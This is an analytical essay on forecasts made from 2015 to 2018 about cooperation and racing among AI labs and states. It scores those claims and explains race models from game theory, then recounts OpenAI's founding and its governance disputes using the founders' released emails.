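# Forecasts of AI cooperation from 2015 to 2018: what was expected, what happened, and what forecasters can learn

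## What people predicted between 2015 and 2018, and how to score it

Forecasts of AI cooperation are claims about whether the companies and states that develop artificial intelligence will work together on safety, give way to a rival who is ahead, or sign agreements as the technology grows powerful. Many date from 2015 to 2018, when lab founders, researchers and policy analysts began to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) as something they might live to see. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual or economically valuable work that people do, though definitions vary by author. Nobody had built it, and most AI systems at the time were narrow, meaning they were good at one task, such as playing Go or transcribing speech.

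Google owned two of the strongest labs, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California. Facebook had a large research group. OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015, and Anthropic did not exist yet. Experts disagreed about when AGI would come, but few ruled it out. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, cited a survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave roughly a 10% chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within ten years, and 25% within twenty. Dafoe warned that nobody knew whether these respondents were good at estimating probabilities.

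People worried about a race because the rewards for winning were large. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) wrote that the company that gets a breakthrough first gains money, prestige and market power, and that teams in a hurry let their safety standards slip. She quoted Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, as saying that if a company stays out while a competitor races, "they will crush you." Race dynamics is the usual name for this pressure to move faster and spend less on safety because a rival may get there first.

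### From the founding of OpenAI to its Charter

In March 2016, three months after OpenAI's launch, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Dafoe later called this the closest AI had come to a "Sputnik moment", a public shock that can start a national race, though he limited this mainly to East Asian countries that esteem Go.

In early January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought researchers and industry leaders to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss limits on their own field. The organisers had surveyed attendees beforehand on a draft list of principles. Small groups then reworked the draft, and a final survey measured support for each version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), 23 principles came through, each with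 the backing of at least 90% of participants. Number five in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has the heading "Race Avoidance" and consists of one sentence: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." (Number eighteen, "AI Arms Race", is about lethal autonomous weapons, and people sometimes confuse the two.)

GeekWire, a technology news site, counted more than 800 signers that month, including Musk, Stephen Hawking and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The total had passed 1,500 by the end of January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported that the endorsers included research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, and that California's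 legislature had just adopted a resolution in support. The research leaders signed as individuals, and the text does not bind their employers, set a date or name anyone to check compliance.

On 12 October 2017, participants at a Tokyo workshop endorsed a statement titled "Cooperation for Beneficial AI", according to the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* (2017). At a symposium held alongside it, the researcher Danit Gal presented China's new plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and, according to the Future of Life Institute, called for international coordination on safety and ethics. Early in 2018, the Prague company GoodAI opened a public contest called "Solving the AI Race", with $15,000 in prizes. OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. Dafoe first drafted his agenda in July 2017, and version 1.0 came out in August 2018.

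### Four kinds of statement

The documents mix predictions, conditional forecasts, promises and recommendations. Not all of these count as forecasts, since a recommendation, for example, cannot turn out false.

One of the few plain predictions about racing came from GoodAI. It held its first workshop on the subject, which GoodAI (2017) described as "step 0", in Prague on 29 May 2017, and a second, with fourteen participants, in Tokyo on 13 October. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote the report on the Tokyo meeting, which Rosa (2017) announced on 4 December in *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo*. They argued that "business as usual" progress in narrow AI would probably not give anyone a transformative advantage. They thought competitive pressure would likely grow and might harm cooperation, but that "such continued progress is unlikely to spark a 'winner takes all' race".

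They immediately hedged this, writing that it was unclear whether AGI would come in the next decades, or whether specialised systems might be powerful enough to set off such a race anyway, so it was prudent to rule nothing out. One of the report's listed assumptions gives a date. It says that at some point, "possibly 15 years" on, the world would enter a widely recognised, winner-takes-all race to self-improving AGI, which points to about 2032. The report also lists three counter-assumptions, one of which is that the race will still be incremental in fifteen years. The list is a sensible aid to discussion, but it covers too many outcomes, nearly all of them, to be useful as a forecast.

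A conditional forecast ties the outcome to a condition. Dafoe's agenda consists mostly of questions, and good ones. Is a race more dangerous when the leader's margin is small? Could a leading team keep its lead by closing off its research? Which coalitions of states are likely, and what event might set off a race in the first place? In the part on how to avoid or end a race, though, he committed himself to some conjectures. International cooperation on transformative AI becomes more likely, he wrote, under six conditions:

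1. The parties see a strong common interest in a deal.
2. They already trust each other.
3. They agree on what compliance would consist of.
4. Anyone can check compliance easily, quickly and in public.
5. A party loses little if the other side cheats, for instance because a cheat would need a long time to pull decisively ahead.
6. There is otherwise little to gain by cheating.

Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other fields on the last four. He thought it might do better on common interest, if the parties came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human survival, and on trust, because China and the West then had a fairly cooperative relationship by the standards of earlier arms races. He gave no thresholds, so no single failed negotiation could prove him wrong, but a reader in 2026 can check whether the trouble arose where he expected it.

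In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh make this sort of claim exact with a formal model, which they note Dafoe's agenda lacks. Their model has two profit-seeking firms facing a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The danger rises as the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety. If the risk is low enough, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race. If it is high, restraint is stable and mutual racing is not. In between, either can happen. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems from each other for a while, which fits Dafoe's condition about checking.

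A promise differs from both because the person who makes it helps determine whether it comes true. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did.

The Asilomar principle on race avoidance is a recommendation. It uses the word "should", so signing it did not amount to predicting that races would be avoided. If anything, people tend to recommend what they doubt will happen unprompted. Conn interviewed two academics about the principle who thought cooperation was important but expected difficulties. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought active cooperation was all the more important, but also "quite hard" and difficult to police. The philosopher Susan Schneider called it very important and expected trouble from countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. It would be a mistake to score either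 of them as an optimist whose forecast failed.

### What a scored forecast looks like

Some people in the same circles did make forecasts that could be proved wrong. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, published on 4 January 2018, the AI policy researcher Brundage (2018) graded thirteen claims about AI progress that he had published a year earlier. Each had a confidence level and a deadline. For example, he had given an 80% chance that by the end of 2017 the best AI system's median score across several dozen Atari games would be between 300% and 500% of a professional game tester's. DeepMind's Ape-X system reached 434%, so he marked the claim true. He had given a 70% chance of clearly superhuman play at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously hard Atari game, and marked that claim false.

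Seven forecasts came out true and four false. One was not due until the end of 2018. The last depended on another forecast that had failed, so he set it aside. To sum up such a record, forecasters use the Brier score: take the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if not), square it, and average over all the forecasts. An 80% forecast that comes true costs 0.04, and a 70% forecast that fails costs 0.49. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Brundage got 0.22, "slightly better than chance" in his words. (His sum includes the forecast that he had meant to leave out. Without it the score is 0.21.)

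Brundage asked two outside experts to help with the grading. One of them, Marc Bellemare, pointed out that Ape-X had used far more computing power than earlier systems. On comparable resources the best median was 223%, and the forecast would have failed. Brundage still counted it as correct because he had not mentioned computing power. He was stricter about his forecast that one of the three best programs in a *StarCraft* tournament would use deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. The fourth-placed program used it, and he marked himself wrong.

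No one did anything comparable for cooperation. The table sets his Atari forecast beside the claims about racing and cooperating.

| Claim | Kind | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage: median Atari score of 300–500% | Prediction | End of 2017 | 80% |
| Rosa and colleagues: narrow AI will not start a winner-takes-all race | Prediction | None | "Unlikely" |
| Rosa and colleagues: a widely recognised race to self-improving AGI | Prediction | "Possibly 15 years" | None |
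| Dafoe: cooperation is more likely under six conditions | Conditional forecast | None | None |
| OpenAI: will assist a safe rival close to AGI | Promise | None; depends on a trigger | None |
| Future of Life Institute: teams should cooperate on safety | Recommendation | None | None |

None of these claims about cooperation has both a probability and a date. The Charter comes closest with its example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but that is the chance of AGI arriving, not of OpenAI then stepping aside. People gave numbers for the technology but not for the politics. Brundage noticed part of this gap in January 2017, when he wrote that most of his forecasts were technical and that the social side was "ripe for well-grounded forecasting". The topics he suggested ranged from AI adoption to job losses but did not include cooperation between labs.

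People already knew how to write forecasts that could be scored. In an appendix on forecasting AI progress, Dafoe asked for targets that matter, track the event they stand for, and are specified so well that no judge will have to ask what the forecaster meant. They should also be uncertain, since people learn most from events with odds near even, and they should not overlap too much. Two of Brundage's seven hits, for example, rest on the same Ape-X result. A forecast of this sort about cooperation, which anyone could have scored, might have read: "By the end of 2022, two of the five leading labs will have tested each other's systems for safety before release; 30%."

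### The marks, and which claims to count

Since the claims of the period are so much looser than Brundage's, true and false will not do for all of them. Five marks cover the cases:

- Came true: the thing happened as described, and by the date if there was one.
- Partly true: a substantial part of it happened, or all of it in a clearly weaker form.
- False: the date passed without it, or events went the other way.
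- Too vague to score: informed people could agree on all the facts and still disagree on the mark.
- Not yet due: the date lies ahead, or the condition or trigger has not occurred.

Rosa and colleagues made a compound claim whose parts need to be scored separately. They correctly expected more competitive pressure. By September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, the heads of the leading American labs were publicly backing a call to slow down. The claim that narrow AI would not start a winner-takes-all race is too vague to score. A defender could argue that the later race was over general-purpose models and so fell outside the claim, while a critic could argue that those models grew out of the business-as-usual progress that was supposed to be harmless. Their fifteen-year assumption cannot be scored yet because the period has not ended.

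A promise's score depends on whether its maker kept it. A broken promise is the maker's failure, and it counts as a forecasting error only for people who expected the maker to keep it. A recommendation gets no score, though it is worth checking whether anyone followed it.

The claims chosen for scoring should include successes as well as failures. A collection of failures can't show how often forecasters were wrong, or whether a habit of thought that appears in the failures was just as common in the successes. For example, all four of Brundage's misses overrated the speed of progress, so someone who saw only those would think him far too optimistic. Yet the confidence levels on his eleven scored forecasts add up to 7.75 expected hits, and he had 7. That is a small sample, but it doesn't suggest he was far too optimistic overall.

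The remedy is to fix the period and subject first, then include every forecast found that fits them, even the gloomy ones. Here the period is 2015 to 2018, and the subject is how labs or states would behave towards one another as AI grew powerful. Musk's remark about being crushed belongs in the set as much as any hopeful charter.

Even a fair sample contains fewer independent opinions than it seems to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, was at Asilomar and both GoodAI workshops. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the centre, was at Asilomar and in Tokyo. In his agenda, Dafoe thanked Tallinn and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said his research group had "almost a dozen" people. Ten matching forecasts from people who meet this often are much weaker evidence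 than ten made independently.

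## How the race models of the time worked

Many of the same people also reasoned about races in the same way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page report, gives the simplest version of this reasoning. It sets out a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute published the report five years before Dafoe's agenda, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thank Ó hÉigeartaigh in the acknowledgements. A journal version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. Most researchers who later modelled AI races started from this model or argued with it.

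### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, since the other teams never finish.

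Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. (Teams could in principle hate each other more than that and prefer the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left this case out.)

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A team can gain at most one point by giving up all its safety, so recklessness rarely decides the race if capabilities range from 0 to 5, but nearly always does if they range from 0 to 0.1. The examples below use a range of 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise.

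Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They did this under three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

### Why the leader cuts corners

The last condition is the easiest to work through. Take two teams, and call the leader's advantage in capability D. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower's average payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower could instead cut its own safety until it overtakes. To do that it must go lower than the leader by more than D, so it ends up with a safety just under s − D, and that is also its payoff as the winner. Overtaking pays if

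s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

So the leader can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is at most D/e. It wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) states the same rule in its extension of the model.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.4. That would give the follower an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. With the same lead and enmity at 1, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.2, and the risk is 80%.

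At enmity 0.5, both teams would do better if they agreed to be fully safe, with the leader getting 1 instead of 0.4 and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader kept to the agreement, the follower could break it, win with a safety level of almost 0.8, and get a payoff of almost 0.8. At enmity 1, the follower has no reason to sign, since it gets nothing either way. In these terms, OpenAI's promise in its Charter to assist a safe rival amounts to a follower's promise to behave as if enmity were 0. A leader that believed that promise could be fully safe with any lead at all.

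The average risk is taken over all the leads that chance might produce. At e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are on average a third apart, so average safety is one third and average risk is about 67%. At e = 0.5, the leader can be fully safe whenever its lead is 0.5 or more, which happens a quarter of the time, and the average risk falls to about 42%.

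Bova and colleagues show one way to reduce effective enmity without changing how firms feel about each other. If all the firms pledge in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, losing the race is less bad for each of them. If they pledge half to causes that every firm values as much as its own profits, effective enmity drops from 1 to 0.5, and average risk drops from 67% to 42%. The effect is smaller if the firms care less about the causes.

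### More teams and more information

Five random numbers between 0 and 1 lie closer together than two, so the leader's average margin shrinks from a third to a sixth. At e = 1 that raises the risk from 67% to 83%. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
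| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five at the same enmity raises the risk in every column. But the risk can fall when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. When capability ranges from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

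The three researchers were surprised to find that ignorance is safest, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own strength or everyone's depends on the values used in the model. Full knowledge is safer in the second row of the table, but more dangerous (42% against 33%) with two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities of up to 2.

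This finding depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that a better score only raises a team's chance of winning. The size of the increase depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 in score gives a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, and 98% at 20. When capabilities are public, rivals who learn that they are far apart take fewer risks, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety sharply. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so openness usually lowers the risk. The paper's historical example is the Manhattan Project, which hurried partly because nobody in America knew how far the Germans had got. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known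 that the Germans would fail.

### The conditions for cooperation

Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, but their model doesn't explain how rivals would come to do any of that. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, took up that question a year after the Charter in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). By their definition, a company cooperates if it keeps its spending on safety, security and social impact at an acceptable level, even if it competes in everything else.

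They describe two companies that each either cooperate or defect. A company should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. Five things make this more likely:

1. High trust: it is more confident that the other will cooperate.
2. Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more.
3. Low exposure: cooperating alone costs less.
4. Low advantage: defecting alone gains less.
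5. Shared downside: mutual defection is worse.

Some made-up numbers show how these interact. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each company, cooperating alone 0, defecting alone 8 and mutual defection 4. If p is the probability that the other company cooperates, then cooperating is worth 10p and defecting is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so cooperating is worth more when p is above 67%. That threshold falls to 44% if defecting alone is worth 5 instead of 8, or to 33% if defecting alone is still worth 8 but mutual defection is worth 1 instead of 4. If defecting alone is worth 12, defecting is worth more at every value of p.

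Between 2015 and 2018, meetings such as Asilomar and the Tokyo workshops worked mainly on building trust. That could lead companies to cooperate if their incentives were already close to favouring it, but not if the gain from getting ahead alone was too large.

The list overlaps a good deal with Dafoe's six conditions of the year before. Dafoe listed agreeing on what compliance means and checking it as separate conditions, whereas Askell and colleagues treat openness mostly as a way to build trust. They admit that their simple game leaves out the possibility that real companies may be unsure whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Their practical advice was modest. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) listed four strategies: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, transparency, and incentives for good standards.

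They also gave two reasons not to be too pessimistic about cooperation because of such games. First, companies interact repeatedly, so they can build trust and punish cheats, and a game played only once makes cooperation look harder than it is. Second, AI development might have no finishing line. It could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which companies still have reason to hurry but none wins permanently.

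### Races with income along the way

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in rounds. Each round brings some revenue, and the first team to finish the final round takes a large prize. Unsafe teams move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their earnings. They may also get caught in any round, in which case they earn nothing for that round. The paper simulates a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well.

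The length of the race mattered most. In the examples, the prize is 10,000 and the market is worth 4 a round. Over 100 rounds the prize averages 100 a round, so everyone races for it. Over a million rounds it averages 0.01, so the steady market revenue matters more.

Suppose unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast as safe ones. In the short race, developers as a group do better by being safe once the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%, but safe behaviour only spreads once that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off without it, because a lone unsafe team takes the whole prize. Adding teams widens this range, since one unsafe team is enough to win. In the long race, safe behaviour is much more common, and the main problem in the model is too much caution when the risk is low.

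These thresholds count only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also hurt the public, safety would be worth having well below 33%. The results also depend on the assumption that every developer competes equally with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) reran the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* with a few highly connected developers and many with few links, which is closer to a real industry. They found far less unsafe behaviour.

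The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also earn profits during the race. One numerical example covers the middle range of risk, where firms may end up either racing or holding back. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers them at rate 1, and safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development. Racing therefore means going 0.5 faster than keeping pace with safety. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If a firm takes its rival's speed as given, racing adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to its own profit growth. Fudenberg and Koh set the danger, in comparable units, at 0.9. Both firms prefer joint restraint because the danger exceeds 0.5, but neither will slow down against a rival who will race whatever happens, because the danger is less than 1.

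The temptation to race can be small. In the same example, a firm with a slight lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If it knows the rival will never slow down in return, it races, because slowing down would earn it about 1.5% less. If the rival would respond in kind, the same slowdown would lead to lasting restraint by both firms. The outcome depends on what the rival will do next, which a model in which teams choose only once cannot show.

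It also explains why the two papers seem to disagree about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues consider knowing a rival's strength mostly bad, because a team in their model can learn only how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use what they learn to respond to a rival that cheats before it has built a big lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could help firms discover cheating sooner.

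### The assumptions against the record

The 2013 model fixes the number of teams, so merging them looks like a dependable remedy. In practice, the number depends on who decides to enter. Google combined DeepMind and Google Brain in 2023, which removed one team, but Musk founded xAI the same year, and people who left OpenAI had already founded Anthropic. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the number matters. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms don't drop out because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

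The model's assumption that the race ends with a single prize has held up badly so far. By December 2026, no lab had built a system that ended the competition. Labs released one AI model after another and took turns in the lead, which looks more like the perpetual race that Askell and colleagues described. The assumption may still prove right if some future system gives its owner a lead that nobody can close. But a forecaster who relied on it in 2016 would have failed to predict a decade in which labs could fall behind and still compete.

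The labs also didn't have to wait until the end of the race to earn money, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell access to their models. A firm with revenue has something to lose in a disaster, and its customers may leave after a scandal. But revenue also funds the next round and rewards whoever gets there first, so it doesn't clearly favour safety. In Han and colleagues' terms, its effect on safety depends on whether the labs think they are in the short race or the long one. A lab that believes AGI is two years away will behave as if only the prize mattered, however good its sales are.

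The 2013 model has no government in it either. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't keep cutting safety to beat each other. They answered that regulators, courts and customers had held the companies to a minimum level of safety. In the model, that minimum is 0. Governments have since begun to regulate AI, though with much weaker rules than those for medicines. Switzerland also has a publicly supported AI project, according to the University of Chicago article. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

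The original model was also too optimistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. Several labs now release systems of similar power within months of one another, and any of them could have a serious accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too, and found that the more it counted, the greater the danger, because each side bears only part of the blame for its own carelessness.

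### An implication is not a forecast

Despite all this, the 2013 model correctly showed that teams can cut corners on safety even when all of them dread a disaster. Ten years later, the heads of the leading labs were warning of catastrophe while spending billions to go faster. The model explains this more easily than greed or ignorance does. But it doesn't follow that the labs cut safety by anything like the amounts in the formulas, since nobody can measure enmity between two companies or put their capability and their safety on the same scale.

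The 67% figure is the chance of disaster if two teams with random capabilities and maximum enmity run one race for one prize. Armstrong and colleagues did not claim that the world was like that, or predict when it would be, so the figure is not wrong just because no such disaster has happened. Askell and colleagues stated explicitly that they were analysing pessimistic scenarios "instead of offering predictions". Neither paper made a forecast, so neither gets one of the five marks.

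The model is also poor evidence that cooperation would fail. Its teams choose separately and cannot make binding agreements, so the race to the bottom follows from how Armstrong and colleagues set up the game. They said that agreements might let teams escape it. Forecasters needed to know whether real labs could make and keep such agreements, and they could not learn that from the model.

A model's implication becomes a forecast when someone claims that its conditions hold in the real world and adds a date and a test. For example, someone using this model in 2016 could have written, "If the gap between the two best labs narrows by 2020, there is a 70% chance that both will spend a smaller share of their budgets on safety than they do now."

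## The open non-profit lab that was meant to calm the race

In the 2013 race model, a leading team can be careful if its rivals wouldn't much mind losing to it. OpenAI's founders hoped to build a lab whose rivals would feel that way. If a non-profit with no shareholders reached AGI first and shared the benefits, other researchers would have less reason to fear its success and could treat it as a partner. The founders also wanted to keep any single company, mainly Google, from owning AGI.

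OpenAI's founders left an unusually full record of their reasoning. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, both sides released private emails, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects most of them. Each side picked emails that helped its case, and some passages are redacted, so the collection is better evidence of what the founders wrote than of how typical those emails were.

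### A neutral group with a rival in mind

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "the answer is almost definitely not", he thought. If AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the fifty or so best researchers. The technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up.

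Altman's first claim is a forecast that has come true so far, since nobody has stopped AI development. But he and Musk responded to it by starting another AI lab, so the forecast was at least partly self-fulfilling. His second claim holds only if a new lab doesn't make Google hurry, and none of the founders discussed that in the released emails from 2015.

They did discuss who would be in charge. In June Altman proposed a board of five (himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) to decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious. In November he planned bylaws requiring staff to get the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity. These rules were sensible for one lab but didn't constrain any other.

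Greg Brockman, another founder, came closest to describing how OpenAI might change the race. On 22 November he told Musk that he hoped they would enter the field "as a neutral group", collaborate widely, and shift the conversation towards humanity winning instead of any one company. He added in brackets that this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk liked the draft announcement, but the others had planned to raise $100 million and he suggested announcing $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending."

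OpenAI, which was meant to be a neutral group, was competing with DeepMind for staff before it launched. On the morning of 11 December, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main conference. Altman's account was second-hand, but OpenAI acted on it. The day after the launch, it raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each member to promise to ignore other offers.

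Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side. Two months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy." OpenAI was supposed to make people care less about who won, but Musk, its biggest donor, cared intensely. In the race model, this is high enmity.

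In the same month, Musk advised his colleagues that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors." That's prudent for a single lab, but if every lab follows the advice, each one works faster than its rivals' real progress would justify, as the Manhattan Project did.

### Why a charity seemed able to compete

The plan also depended on a technical judgement. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the researcher OpenAI had hired away from Google, told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people." He said large computer clusters were worth having but "play a less important role." If he was right, a well-run non-profit could keep up with Google by hiring good people who believed in its mission.

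By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. He explained that a big cluster used to let a lab run more experiments at once but couldn't speed up any single large experiment, so a university group could still compete with Google. Then several groups worked out how to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors, which meant an experiment a hundred times bigger than one machine allowed could finish in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest cluster a serious competitor needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and even the simplest one-against-one version used more than 1,000 processor cores.

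On 12 July he wrote that "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware." In the short run he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. After that, spending would have to grow exponentially. He wrote that OpenAI should have the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras.

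Less than two years after Brockman's "neutral group", Sutskever was proposing to win by a wide margin. A decent argument for this is that, in the race model, a large lead lets a careful team stay careful. But every lab that thinks itself careful can make the same argument, and only one can have the lead.

Sutskever's $10 billion estimate was much too low as a guide to what OpenAI would have to raise to stay in the race. According to Reuters' *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*, OpenAI's computing bill grew from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, five times his figure in a single year. This doesn't strictly prove him wrong, because much of the money pays for answering customers' questions. "Ultimately" might also refer to a later decade with cheaper hardware, so it is too early for a final judgment.

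### The failed talks over control

Even $10 billion was far more than donors were likely to give. On 13 July 2017 Brockman summarised a meeting at which Musk had said that a non-profit had been the right structure at first but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later, after an exchange about China's AI plans, Brockman outlined the path he saw: a non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project. Altman was still explaining the non-profit in 2017 by saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders."

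The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating over the company. OpenAI (2024), in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, initial control and the post of chief executive. Musk wrote in an email that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats, but his influence would shrink to 25% as the board grew to sixteen.

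Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September they sent Musk an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints from the court documents. They told him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his worry that DeepMind's Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", they wrote, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They admitted that they had kept quiet earlier because they feared losing him. Musk replied that afternoon that "discussions are over" and that he would stop paying until they committed to staying with the non-profit.

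These four people had founded a lab together, shared a mission and badly wanted to keep working together, but they still couldn't agree on who should control AGI if they built it. Their disagreement was a reason to doubt that rival companies could settle the same question among themselves. Outsiders couldn't have known about it at the time, because the emails stayed private for years.

On 31 January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman's reply that night is the clearest statement of the ideal. He wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must try their best to remain a non-profit and work harder on safety. He added that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that they wanted to build safe AGI without destroying the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

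The same email contains a plan for custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. Brockman doesn't seem to have felt any tension between this plan and the ideal. He also reported that the rich people he had talked to had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". That April, OpenAI made the ideal a public promise in its Charter, which committed it to stop competing with a safe rival close to AGI.

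Musk left in February. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, at "0%. Not 1%." He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it," and he was right about the scale of the money. OpenAI's later success doesn't refute his forecast, because the forecast assumed no dramatic change and OpenAI's resources changed dramatically soon afterwards.

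### From donations to a trillion-dollar valuation

By then OpenAI knew it could not collect the announced $1 billion as a charity. Its donations totaled $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, non-profit groups and former OpenAI employees. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, March 2024) put Musk's share at less than $45 million.

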